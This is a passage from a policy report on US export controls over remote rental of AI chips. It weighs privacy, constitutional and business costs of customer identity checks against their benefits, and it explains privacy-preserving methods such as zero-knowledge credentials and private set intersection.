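People who live under repressive governments often rely on using virtual private networks, file storage and online forums anonymously. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition warned that identity checks would discourage them from using American services, and that providers might have to turn away anyone they couldn't verify. An exemption for Americans wouldn't help most of these users, who are foreign. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) raised a similar concern about civil-society organisations and marginalised people. The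 Initiative's members include technology companies, human-rights groups, academics and investors.

Suppose an activist in Vietnam rents a small American server and runs a private network on it for twenty friends. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider would have had to keep the activist's identity and access records until two years after the account closed.

Many such users are less anonymous than they might think, because a bank card usually identifies its holder. The proposal would have made a bigger difference to people who pay with cryptocurrency or through a friend. None of these comments includes an estimate of how many people pay in these ways.

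Hackers benefit from the same anonymity. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition replied that identity checks wouldn't stop them, and quoted a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which said that the checks "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse. The committee expected hackers to buy stolen identities, so only honest users would lose their privacy. That is plausible, but it is the judgement of a committee of industry executives, which said that nobody had briefed it on any rigorous studies of the trade-offs.

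Anonymity can matter to someone renting an AI chip. A reporter with leaked documents might rent a single H200 for a day, which would cost $72 at $3 an hour, and run an open-weight model on it so that no chatbot company sees the documents. It is much harder to think of a dissident who needs 758 H200s, or a provider that would lease that many to a customer it couldn't identify.

### Treating people by nationality or ownership

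The November rule looks at where a company is headquartered, which is less discriminatory than looking at each user's nationality. It still treats a Shanghai hospital group and a military supplier alike in deciding whether a licence is needed, although BIS can distinguish between them when it reviews the applications.

Providers could discriminate more than the rule requires. Companies have done this with older export rules. In April 2023 the Justice Department announced that General Motors would pay $365,000 to settle claims that its export-compliance checks had discriminated against workers who weren't US citizens, partly by demanding unnecessary documents from permanent residents. A data-centre operator worried about a penalty might similarly refuse a start-up because its founders have Chinese names, or tell a tenant to keep Chinese engineers off the machines. Screening by login location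 would make this worse, because most people logging in from China may work for honest companies.

The bills in Congress come closer to regulating individuals. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) would let BIS control access by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and by any "person subject to the jurisdiction of" those countries' governments. That seems to include an American living in Shanghai, and it might include a Chinese student in Toronto, since governments claim some authority over their citizens abroad. However, the bill covers only access from outside the United States, through IaaS, where the commerce secretary has found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

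The April 2025 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access and Security Act* referred simply to a "foreign person", which would include a German as well as a Chinese customer. Baker McKenzie notes that the version the House passed also requires officials to determine that the use could pose a serious risk.

Concern for privacy doesn't necessarily mean opposing controls on remote access. Senator Ron Wyden, long one of the Senate's leading critics of government surveillance, introduced the Senate bill with Senator Dave McCormick. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025), in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, argued that if the United States can forbid the export of a technology, it should be able to control remote access to it. This is a good answer to anyone who accepts the existing export controls, but it won't persuade people who think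 those controls already rely too much on nationality.

Officials have already used export law to restrict access to AI models by nationality. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a letter in which the commerce secretary told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer two of its models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on controls meant for military and intelligence users. Anthropic shut down access to the models. IAPS supports the Remote Access Security Act but warns that too broad a version could give the government "sweeping authority over ordinary software services".

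### What could happen to the stored records

Usage records can reveal what a researcher plans to do. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to report to BIS foreign customers who might train a large model with potential uses in cyber-attacks. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that existing models could already help attackers write code, and that the proposal's definition of such models also mentioned disinformation and social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or access). Almost any large language model can help with those. BIS could have learned the training dates and payment details of a university group in Seoul, for example, before the group had published anything. The technical conditions that BIS planned to publish might have excluded most such projects, and its summary of the November rule contains no similar reporting duty.

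Critics also expect governments to find new uses for the records. The Global Network Initiative warned that governments would order providers holding large amounts of customer data to hand it over. The SWIFT programme, in which the Treasury searched banks' payment messages for terrorists, is a precedent. Businesses may want the data too. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, the Motion Picture Association argued for a definition of IaaS broad enough to include web hosting and domain registration, presumably because verified names would make it easier for film studios to sue pirates.

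In 2024, BIS proposed leaving the records with providers. That would have prevented officials from browsing a central database, but the records could still have been used in cases that didn't involve hacking. A provider that had verified a customer's address for BIS might have had to give that address to a company suing the customer, because the Stored Communications Act restricts providers from disclosing such records to American government bodies but not to anyone else.

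All three advocacy groups also expected the records to attract hackers, and the Center for Democracy & Technology noted that a rule against cyber-attacks would create new targets for them. Companies that must identify customers have since lost such data. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed customer-support workers abroad to copy information about almost 70,000 customers, including images of identity documents. Encryption, which BIS suggested in 2024, gives little protection against an employee who is allowed to see the files.

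The more data providers keep, and the longer they keep it, the more thieves could steal. The Center for Democracy & Technology called the two-year retention period disproportionate because it applied to every foreign customer, however low the risk. It wanted providers to keep less information for less time, which would also fit better with European privacy law. A data centre with forty large tenants might hold identity documents for a few hundred owners and directors, while a general cloud company could have millions of account holders. A theft from the data centre would affect far fewer people, though it would still be serious for them.

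### What the US Constitution protects

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. The Consumer Choice Center argued that the 2024 proposal would violate it by requiring providers to keep customer records and notify the authorities without a court order or any suspicion. Past Supreme Court decisions give little support to this argument against record-keeping, but somewhat more to the argument against routine reports and detailed logs.

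Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents obtained a suspected bootlegger's cheques and deposit slips from his banks, and the Supreme Court held that he had no protected interest in them. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), a phone company recorded the numbers a robbery suspect dialled. As Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026) recounts, the Court held that a person has "no legitimate expectation of privacy" in such information.

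The government can also require companies to create such records. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Court upheld a law that made banks keep records of their customers' transactions. It reasoned that the record-keeping was not a search as long as the government still needed legal process to see the records. The Court also upheld a requirement that banks report large cash transactions, but two justices in the majority warned that significantly extending the reporting requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions.

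Companies also have some protection. Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' details and show them to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could go to jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection power because owners could not get a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before facing punishment. The owners hadn't challenged the duty to keep the records. The Court allows looser rules for a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing, and officials might argue that selling controlled chips should count as one.

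In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to months of mobile-phone location records. It extended that decision on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, holding that obtaining even two hours of a person's phone location data is a search. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a warrant to make Google identify phones that had been nearby, and the Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. According to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), the Court saw "a world of difference" between location data and the cheques and dialled numbers in the older third-party doctrine cases.

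The table shows how these decisions would probably apply to an American customer of an American provider.

| Decision | Customer identity | Access logs |
|---|---|---|
| *Miller* and *Smith* | Unprotected, since company papers and payment details resemble bank records | Probably unprotected, since network addresses resemble dialled numbers |
| *California Bankers* | Government can make providers keep the records, and perhaps report very large deals | Government can make providers keep logs, but reporting every login would go well beyond what the Court upheld |
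| *Patel* | Provider must be able to seek review before punishment for refusing a demand | Same |
| *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* | Little effect | Customer's best argument that officials need a warrant |

Access logs are the hardest case because they can reveal an engineer's working hours and travel. The law firm Fenwick thinks lawyers may use *Chatrie* in disputes over other data that reveal people's movements and routines. If a court ruled that access logs were protected, officials would probably need a warrant even for a single day's records, because the Court said the amount of information doesn't matter.

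Login records are only loosely comparable to phone location records. Google's records located a phone to within about twenty metres roughly every two minutes, and the Court compared them to a personal journal. An engineer might log in five times a day, and the network address might give the wrong city. Logging in to an employer's rented cluster is also less a part of private life than carrying a phone. Since *Carpenter*, several federal appeals courts have still treated network addresses as unprotected. The lawyer William Fallon notes that Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy even in their unprotected Google searches, which can be far more intimate than login times. But that court ruled before *Chatrie*, and other courts may now decide differently.

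Foreigners abroad have much less protection. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment didn't apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. Appeals courts have since allowed the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, even when the collection takes place inside the United States. In a 2020 case about funding for health organisations, the Court said more generally that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution.

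The November rule applies only to data centres abroad, so most people it affects can't rely on these cases. In the hypothetical Malaysian lease, neither the Malaysian operator nor the engineer in Shenzhen would have a Fourth Amendment claim against BIS. An American working for the Singapore tenant would keep some protection, although courts don't generally require warrants for searches abroad.

The Stored Communications Act can help foreigners more, because it protects customers of American providers regardless of nationality. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that the law containing the Act protected an Indian citizen's emails on Microsoft's servers. The Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the Act may require a court order for the running log of network addresses that BIS wanted in 2024, although a subpoena is enough for temporarily assigned addresses.

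### When the customer is a company

A threshold based on computing power can separate most individuals from most companies. The customers in this table are illustrative, and their costs assume a price of $3 an hour per H200.

| Customer | H200s | Share of the November threshold | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter analysing leaked documents | 1 | 0.1% | $72 |
| Small research group | 8 | 1% | $576 |
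| Well-funded university laboratory | 64 | 8% | $4,608 |
| Company just above the threshold | 758 | 100% | $54,576 |

An identity check could expose a reporter's confidential project, or the home addresses and working hours of a few people in a research group. A provider can usually check a company above the threshold without recording what each engineer does. For companies that large, the main remaining civil-liberties concerns are discrimination by nervous providers and misuse of the owners' personal details. Companies may also worry about their trade secrets, but that is more a commercial interest than a civil liberty.

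This separation no longer holds if BIS adds a data centre's Chinese customers together, because the centre may then have to ask the reporter and the research group who they are.

A fixed threshold will also cover smaller customers as chips improve. About 300 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors already reach it. If chips doubled in speed every two years, 38 would be enough after six years, about half of a current 72-processor rack. Something similar happened in banking, where the Treasury set the threshold for reporting cash transactions at $10,000 in 1972 and left it there for more than fifty years, while prices rose more than sevenfold. BIS could avoid this by raising the threshold regularly, but that would let Chinese companies rent more computing power without a licence.

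The Senate's bill sets no minimum amount of computing power, so BIS could regulate much smaller rentals, including those in American data centres. The bill would end BIS's power over remote access after ten years. It would also require a public report within one year, part of which would cover how to maximise privacy for licence applicants, but not for the customers whom providers have to check.

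## What would it cost business, and what would it catch?

Checking who owns a company that rents thousands of AI chips should cost a tiny fraction of the rent. Checking every customer would cost a far larger share, especially for small providers. Banks' experience suggests that investigators would never use most of the results. Since November, data-centre operators have lost much more from cancelled leases and halted shipments than they are likely to spend on checks.

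### What business groups objected to in 2024

Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, Voci (2024) opposed BIS's plan to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers. He expected providers to need entire new compliance teams, like those at banks, which small companies and new entrants might be unable to afford. He also warned that small providers might avoid looking for abuse on their own systems, since finding it and telling others could create legal liability. If BIS went ahead, he wanted lighter rules for small and low-risk providers, at least two years to prepare, and an exemption for customers from allied countries.

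Like other critics, Voci doubted that the checks would catch many hackers, partly because hackers move quickly. He cited the security company CrowdStrike, which found that intruders in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes to spread from the first computer they broke into. That speed is a good reason not to rely on identity checks to stop an attack in progress. It matters less for chip controls, because a company training a large model needs the same cluster for weeks or months, which gives the provider time to investigate.

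Voci drew on the 2023 report by the presidential advisory committee on telecommunications (NSTAC). The committee's doubts about identity checks also rested on judgement rather than rigorous studies. Voci wanted the government to promote good practices for detecting abuse instead of identity checks. He knew of no study comparing know-your-customer (KYC) requirements across the sector.

### Why small providers would pay proportionally more

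The objection about small companies has the best evidence, though that evidence comes from banks. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office published a study of what eleven American banks spent complying with anti-money-laundering rules. The costs came to about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks, but less than 1% at each of the three largest.

The same would probably happen with chips. A provider that rented out 1,000 H200s all year at $3 an hour would take in about $26 million. Two compliance officers costing $150,000 each would use up 1.1% of that. A provider with 100,000 chips could hire twenty such officers for about 0.1% of its revenue.

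The cost also depends on how thorough the check is. The table compares a $10 automated identity check with a $20,000 ownership investigation by analysts and lawyers. Both prices are invented to illustrate the difference in scale.

| Rental | Rent | $10 check as a share of rent | $20,000 investigation as a share of rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small server for a year | $120 | 8% | 167 times the rent |
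| Eight H200s for a weekend | $1,150 | 0.9% | 17 times the rent |
| 758 H200s for a year | $20 million | Almost nothing | 0.1% |
| 10,000 H200s for a year | $263 million | Almost nothing | 0.008% |

A thorough investigation makes no commercial sense for the first two customers but is a minor expense for the last two. Congress could raise the cost of small rentals by passing the Remote Access Security Act. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the trade lawyer Wise (2026) expects that companies would have to document each transaction. This would be much harder for a cloud company with millions of short rentals than for a landlord with forty leases, unless BIS exempted small customers.

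### How many customers would need a thorough check?

Supporters of monitoring reply that few contracts are large enough to matter. Nobody has published a count, but we can calculate an upper limit. Cloud companies have about 11 million H100-equivalents to rent to customers other than the leading American AI labs, according to the subtraction estimate. If customers rented them all in blocks of 758, just enough to exceed the November rule's threshold, there would be about 14,500 contracts worldwide. The real number must be much lower, because many customers rent far fewer chips and some rent far more. Even 14,500 investigations a year at $20,000 each would cost $290 million, or about 0.1% of the annual rent on those H100-equivalents at $3 an hour each.

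Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, argues that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. Both claims can be true. Nearly every AI data centre has enough chips to exceed the threshold if it rents them to Chinese companies, so nearly every operator has to ask customers who owns them. But each operator may have only a few customers that rent enough chips to exceed the threshold alone. More customers would exceed it if BIS combined the chips rented by all of a site's Chinese customers.

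A fixed threshold could also reach smaller customers sooner if chip speed more than doubles every two years. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) wrote that some of its members' products had nearly quadrupled in TPP over two years. At that rate, about 75 top processors would be enough to exceed the threshold after two years.

Large providers already check whether large customers can pay, since a failed $20 million lease would hurt. These checks lower the cost of complying because the provider already has accounts, contracts and people to question. But they are weak evidence that providers would find hidden owners. A subsidiary of a rich Chinese company would easily pass a credit check, and until November a provider outside the United States usually had little legal reason to object to its parent.

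Monitoring has a commercial cost as well as an administrative one, because a list of tenants and their chips is valuable to competitors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*, Nvidia reportedly told cloud companies that they could lease its chips only to customers it had approved, and some partners objected. Nvidia would presumably need to know who the customers were. Amazon and Google rent out Nvidia's chips but also design their own, so they would have good reason not to give Nvidia such a list.

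### Halted shipments and cancelled leases

The November rule disrupted business within weeks. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries named in the rule, according to a Korean outlet, Chosun Biz, that Nanos and colleagues cite. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. Operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have put loans for related projects on hold. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia also warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits.

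SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. Southeast Asia could lose much more, since about 32–63% of its data-centre capacity is linked to China, according to Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026). Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, warned that the rule could end the region's data-centre boom. Singapore's government was still assessing the effects at the time.

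These losses come mostly from restricting Chinese companies rather than from identifying them. A Malaysian operator whose tenant is openly Chinese would lose the lease even if ownership checks were free. Some of the halted shipments probably result from the separate licence requirement for five countries, which can apply even if no Chinese company will use the chips.

The $12.58 billion also overstates the industry's total loss, because other customers can rent the chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that the restrictions may free up capacity for American labs in the short term. But operators may have to accept lower rent from new tenants. SpaceX has already cut its rent for Blackwell chips by almost 30%, and a lot of other capacity is coming onto the market.

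Licence applications could make monitoring itself expensive. Reuters reported in August 2025 that BIS had taken an average of 38 days per export licence application in the 2023 financial year, and that a later backlog was the longest in more than thirty years. A provider that left 758 H200s idle for 38 days while waiting for a decision would lose about $2.1 million in rent, around a hundred times the $20,000 cost of the investigation. An honest customer with complicated ownership could face the same delay if a nervous provider applied for an unnecessary licence.

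*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) supports some restrictions on China but argues that badly designed ones harm American interests. For customer checks, a quick and predictable answer from BIS would probably save companies more money than a shorter form.

### Would customers leave for foreign clouds or Chinese chips?

American providers have a fair complaint about rules that apply to them but not to their competitors. The 2024 proposal covered only American providers, so a customer who objected to the identity checks could have gone to a German one. Voci thought the proposal would help foreign cloud companies, which he said generally don't verify identities, and he was particularly worried about Chinese companies selling below cost in emerging markets.

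The November rule largely avoids this problem because BIS attached it to the chips, so German and Malaysian providers have the same duty as American ones. A careful provider should no longer lose Chinese-owned customers to a careless one, provided BIS enforces the rule fairly evenly. Without enforcement, companies may ignore a common rule. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe posing as customers and emailing thousands of companies that set up shell companies in more than 180 countries. International standards required proper identification, but nearly half of those that replied didn't ask for it. Sellers in tax havens followed the standards more often than sellers in rich countries such as the United States.

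A common rule can't stop customers from switching to chips outside American control. The Semiconductor Industry Association predicted that the AI Diffusion Rule would push foreign customers towards alternatives, even less advanced ones, and noted that Alibaba and Huawei were expanding their cloud businesses abroad. It also expected the rule to concentrate the market in a few large cloud companies at the expense of smaller American ones. The association's members stood to lose sales, and the Diffusion Rule was much broader than the November rule, with licensing and quotas across most of the world. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so these predictions remain untested. The shortage of Chinese chips for export makes a switch unlikely for now.

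European governments might also trust American clouds less. Voci feared that they would see the identity records as a new route for American surveillance and cite them to justify programmes such as SecNumCloud, a French security certification designed partly to protect data from foreign laws.

Similar warnings have a mixed record. After Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance programmes in 2013, ITIF predicted that US cloud companies could lose $22–35 billion over three years. Warnings that ordinary customers would leave in large numbers have fared badly so far. European providers' share of their own market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, according to Synergy Research Group, even though during that period Congress passed the CLOUD Act and the EU's top court struck down an agreement on sending data to the United States. American companies might have grown even faster without the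 distrust. Market share is also weak evidence about defence ministries and hospitals, which care more about foreign access than the average customer does.

### What banks report and what investigators use

Banks have decades of experience with KYC. An American bank verifies its customers when they open accounts and then uses software to flag unusual payments. An analyst reviews each flagged payment, and if it still looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious-activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, and must not tell the customer. Banks and other financial companies filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 financial year.

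The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 banks in *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 the banks spent about $2.4 billion on compliance, reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. At the median bank, investigators followed up on about 4% of the reports. If that share applied to all the reports, there would have been about 25,600 follow-ups, or one for every 625 alerts. The whole compliance budget works out to about $3,750 per report.

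Those figures make the reports look less useful than they are, because an investigator can search a report in FinCEN's database without ever contacting the bank. In a survey of six federal law enforcement agencies, the Government Accountability Office found that more than 72% of personnel had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. So the database is valuable even though a typical report may never help an investigation. In Europe, however, authorities investigated only about 10% of suspicious-transaction reports further, a share that had barely changed since 2006, according to Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017).

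Banks have good reason to report too much, because they can face very large penalties for missing a criminal but rarely any for an unnecessary report. In 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion after failing to monitor most of its transactions, which allowed criminals to launder hundreds of millions of dollars. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts explains that as fines rise, banks report more harmless transactions to protect themselves, and investigators find it harder to pick out the useful reports. Beyond some point, higher fines can therefore reduce the number of criminals caught.

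### How much criminal money do the checks stop?

Authorities seize very little of the money that criminals launder. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that they seized and froze less than 1% of it, probably about 0.2%. Ronald Pol estimated in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) that money-laundering controls recovered about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1%. He put the cost of compliance at more than a hundred times the amount recovered.

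Both calculations depend on guesses about the total amount of criminal money, because criminals don't report it. Cost estimates are uncertain too. LexisNexis Risk Solutions put the cost of compliance in the United States and Canada at $61 billion in 2023, but it sells compliance products and benefits when the problem looks large. Seizure figures also leave out crimes that the checks deter and convictions that rely on bank records but recover little money. The evidence shows fairly convincingly that banks pay a lot for each dollar seized, but it can't show how much crime there would be without the checks.

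Deterrence could be a bigger part of the benefit for chip rentals. Tencent and INF Tech rented chips openly because it was generally legal. Under the November rule, a provider can do a short ownership check and then refuse such customers or apply for a licence, so there is nothing to seize or uncover. Counting only the shell companies that providers exposed would therefore miss most of the rule's effect. But some departing Chinese customers may switch to smuggled chips or hidden leases, so not every departure should count as a success.

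### The US ownership register

Congress tried to make it easier to find out who is behind shell companies with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021. From January 2024, most small American companies had to tell FinCEN who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control over them. FinCEN expected more than 32 million companies to report, at a total cost of about $22 billion in the first year, or an average of nearly $700 each.

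After a series of lawsuits, the Treasury announced in March 2025 that it would not enforce the law against American citizens or companies, and FinCEN then exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, so the number of companies the register covered fell by more than 99%. The Treasury presented the change as relief for small businesses.

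The register would have given chip providers little direct help. FinCEN could share it with banks and certain officials but not with cloud companies, and it listed individual owners rather than the headquarters of an ultimate parent. The Singapore company in the hypothetical Malaysian lease would not have had to report unless it registered to do business in the United States. The retreat matters more when a Chinese developer uses a shell company in Delaware. American officials could have checked what the company told its provider against the owners it reported to FinCEN. Now they have to get the owners' names from banks, state records or the company itself.

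The political opposition may be more relevant than the lost data. Tens of millions of honest companies had to fill in forms so that investigators could find a small number of criminals, and the policy lasted little more than a year. Identifying everyone who rents a server would create similar opposition, but rules for companies that spend $20 million a year on chips would affect far fewer people.

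### How far banking is a guide

Shell companies can deceive cloud providers in the same way they deceive banks, and providers have a similar incentive to protect themselves. The November rule doesn't appear to require routine reports of suspicious customers, so providers are more likely to refuse honest customers than to send BIS too many reports. Banks have already refused such customers. In 2015 Merchants Bank of California couldn't meet its regulator's demands at an acceptable cost, so it closed the accounts of companies that handled most remittances from the United States to Somalia, and many families lost their usual way of sending money home.

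Voci rejected the comparison with banks for a different reason. Banks follow international standards for verifying customers, and their regulators cooperate across borders, while the cloud industry has no equivalent. This makes it harder for a provider in Malaysia to rely on a check by a reseller in Singapore. The November rule gives both companies a reason to ask about ownership, but no common procedure or way to confirm the answers.

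Chip rentals are much easier to supervise in other respects. A criminal can move money through several countries in a day, while a large cluster stays in one building. There are also thousands of banks, and 19 of them received 16 million alerts in a single year. At most about 14,500 rental contracts could exceed the threshold, so providers could spend days checking each customer. A smaller share of their suspicions should be false alarms than if they screened everyone.

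That advantage would disappear if BIS copied the banks' rules too closely. If it required a report on every login from China, for example, a data centre whose honest tenants employ Chinese engineers could send thousands of reports a month, and an official would have to find the one report about a shell company.

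## Can access be checked while revealing less?

Providers could check most large customers without giving anyone a history of their logins. The simplest ways to reveal less are to check fewer customers, keep fewer records and send less to governments. Cryptography helps when companies or countries need to combine records that they don't want to show each other. Each method makes some evasion harder to detect, and none can verify that a company gave its real identity when it signed up.

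### Checking only large customers

A threshold protects small customers because providers don't have to ask about them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that checking only direct buyers of large amounts of AI computing power would put "almost no privacy burdens on consumers". But providers would learn nothing new about small customers, including most hackers, or about large customers that split their rentals. Some American bank customers have split large cash transactions to stay below the reporting threshold, and Egan and Heim expect some AI developers to do the same with computing power.

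They also expect most customers to use either far less than the threshold or far more, so few honest ones would be close to it. That is plausible for their own GPT-4-sized threshold but less so for BIS's, because many ordinary start-ups could be renting several hundred H200s. They proposed early warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. Under BIS's rule, those warnings would come at 379 and 607 H200s, so a provider could ask who owns the customer before it reached the threshold of 758.

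The unit of the threshold also affects how much providers have to record. Under BIS's speed-based threshold, a provider needs to know only what a customer is renting now. A limit on total operations would require it to keep a running history of each customer's use. Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate both speed and total operations, because a developer could train part of a model at one provider and finish it at another. Its total at each might be below the limit, but the speed at which it used computing power would still reveal the training.

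### Leaving the records with the provider

Governments can check access without holding their own copies of customer files. Heim and colleagues suggest that in many cases providers should keep these files and disclose them only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant. For other checks, a provider could report a customer only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Regulators might still require automatic reports of very large training runs.

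Officials could then find a hidden user only if the provider became suspicious or the officials already knew whose file to request. The arrangement also relies on providers to report their own paying customers. Heim and colleagues think providers and AI developers are unusually tempted to collude on false reports when they have close financial ties, as Microsoft does with OpenAI and Amazon does with Anthropic. BIS took a similar risk in January 2026 when it made Chinese buyers of H200s responsible for keeping out unauthorised remote users.

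Inspectors can reduce this risk with spot checks. If they read 20 of a provider's 400 customer files each year, a provider that falsified one file would have a 5% chance of being caught that year, while one that falsified 40 would have an 88% chance. The other 380 customers' files would stay private. Egan and Heim also suggest paying employees who report violations, which would help uncover false files that look genuine.

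### Sending totals and deleting logs

A provider can often report a total instead of the records behind it. For the hypothetical lease in Malaysia, it could send one line with a customer number, the country of the ultimate parent's headquarters, the dates and the total of 15.8 million TPP. The access log for the same ninety days would contain about 6,400 logins. Officials could apply the November rule to that tenant using only the line, though they would need an inspection to confirm its accuracy. The line would not help an investigator find out which account had attacked a hospital.

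Heim and colleagues also think aggregated, anonymised data could help in planning AI policy. But even a total can reveal a single customer's activity. If a provider reports its combined rentals to Chinese-owned customers every month and one new customer arrives, the increase shows how much that customer rented. Statistics agencies deal with this by withholding totals that cover too few companies, and a chip regulator could do the same.

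Providers could also delete logs much sooner than BIS's 2024 proposal would have allowed. If the Malaysian provider deleted each login record after thirty days, a thief or an official could get only about 2,100 of the tenant's logins at a time. But investigations can start late or take years. When BIS blacklisted Megaspeed, officials had been investigating it since 2024, long enough for a thirty-day log to be overwritten many times.

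A provider could keep the allocation records for years, since they contain little personal information, and delete the logins after a month or two. If officials suspected a particular tenant, they could order the provider to stop deleting that tenant's logs. American investigators can already make many providers preserve a customer's existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 if they ask again. An order like this would preserve evidence about one suspect without keeping everyone's logins, but it couldn't recover records the provider had already deleted.

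### Separating identity from usage

One organisation can hold the identity file and another the usage records. For instance, an auditor could examine the Singapore company's ownership papers and assign the company a customer number. The regulator would receive the chip totals under that number without knowing whose they were. If a total looked suspicious, the regulator would need a court order to get the name from the auditor.

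A hacker would then have to break into both organisations to connect names with usage. The separation fails if the two share their files informally, or if the usage is so distinctive that anyone in the industry can guess whose it is. It also hides little from the provider, which has probably spent weeks negotiating with the tenant. It slows urgent investigations, so it suits routine ownership checks better than investigations of cyber-attacks in progress.

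### Proving where a parent company is without showing the papers

The Singapore company may want to prove that its ultimate parent isn't in a listed country without giving the provider its shareholder register. It could do this with a digital credential:

1. An issuer, such as an auditor or a company registry, examines the ownership papers.
2. The issuer creates a file containing the parent's name, its headquarters and an expiry date, and signs it with a secret key. Any later change to the file makes the signature invalid.
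3. The provider sends the company a random challenge and the current list of countries.
4. The company's software replies with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the company has a validly signed file and that the headquarters in it isn't in a listed country.
5. The provider checks the proof with the issuer's public key. It learns that the statement is true but doesn't see the file.

It is possible to prove something about a file without showing it. Suppose Alice has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. The friend holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, Alice could only guess. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million, so after twenty correct answers the friend is convinced,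 yet he still doesn't know which ball is red. In a credential system, the random challenge has the same purpose as the swapping, because the company can't reliably answer it without a signed file that meets the condition.

A simpler certificate would often be enough. The issuer could sign a statement that the parent company wasn't in a listed country on a given date, with no other details. A zero-knowledge proof is more useful when the list changes, because the company can prove the updated statement without going back to the issuer.

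Proofs of this kind already work for individuals. In 2025 Google added zero-knowledge proofs of age to its Wallet app and published the code. European Union countries are due to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026 that let people disclose selected facts instead of a whole document. Credentials for companies are less developed. The European Commission proposed business wallets in November 2025. The non-profit Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation oversees a system of company identifiers, which also has a digitally signed version. Companies in that system normally report their ultimate parent, but they can decline for several reasons, and the system defines a parent by accounting rules, which may differ from BIS's definition. No issuer appears to offer a credential designed for renting AI chips.

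BIS might not accept such a proof. The due diligence it requires also covers minority owners, so the issuer would have to check and certify more than the parent company's location. Seeing less also creates a legal risk for the provider. If it relied on a proof and ignored other warning signs, officials could accuse it of deliberately refusing to investigate.

The most serious weakness is that a shell company can deceive the issuer with false papers, and the provider then receives a mathematically valid proof of a false statement. The credential can make this kind of fraud easier, because a provider that saw the papers itself might have noticed a virtual office or a strange shareholder register. A credential also can't show that a genuinely Singaporean company has secretly sublet its cluster. Frequent renewal would catch some changes of ownership, but only if the issuer looked for new evidence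 each time.

### Comparing lists without exchanging them

An agency may want to know whether companies it is investigating rent chips from a particular provider. If it sends the provider a list of those companies, they might be alerted. If the provider sends its customer list, the agency learns about hundreds of companies it has no reason to investigate. With private set intersection, the agency can learn which names appear on both lists without either side handing over its list.

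In one common method, the agency and the provider convert each company's registration number into a new number in the same way. They agree on a large prime, and each chooses a secret power. To disguise an entry, a party raises the number to its own secret power, divides by the prime and keeps the remainder. If both parties disguise an entry in turn, the result is the same whichever goes first.

Suppose a company's number is 4, the prime is 23, the provider's secret is 3 and the agency's secret is 5. The provider calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. The agency then calculates 18⁵, which leaves 3. If the agency goes first, 4⁵ = 1,024 leaves 12, and the provider then calculates 12³ = 1,728, which also leaves 3. The result is the same in either order, so the agency can recognise a match. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work out the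 secrets.

The comparison then has three steps:

1. The provider disguises its customers, shuffles them and sends them to the agency, which disguises them again.
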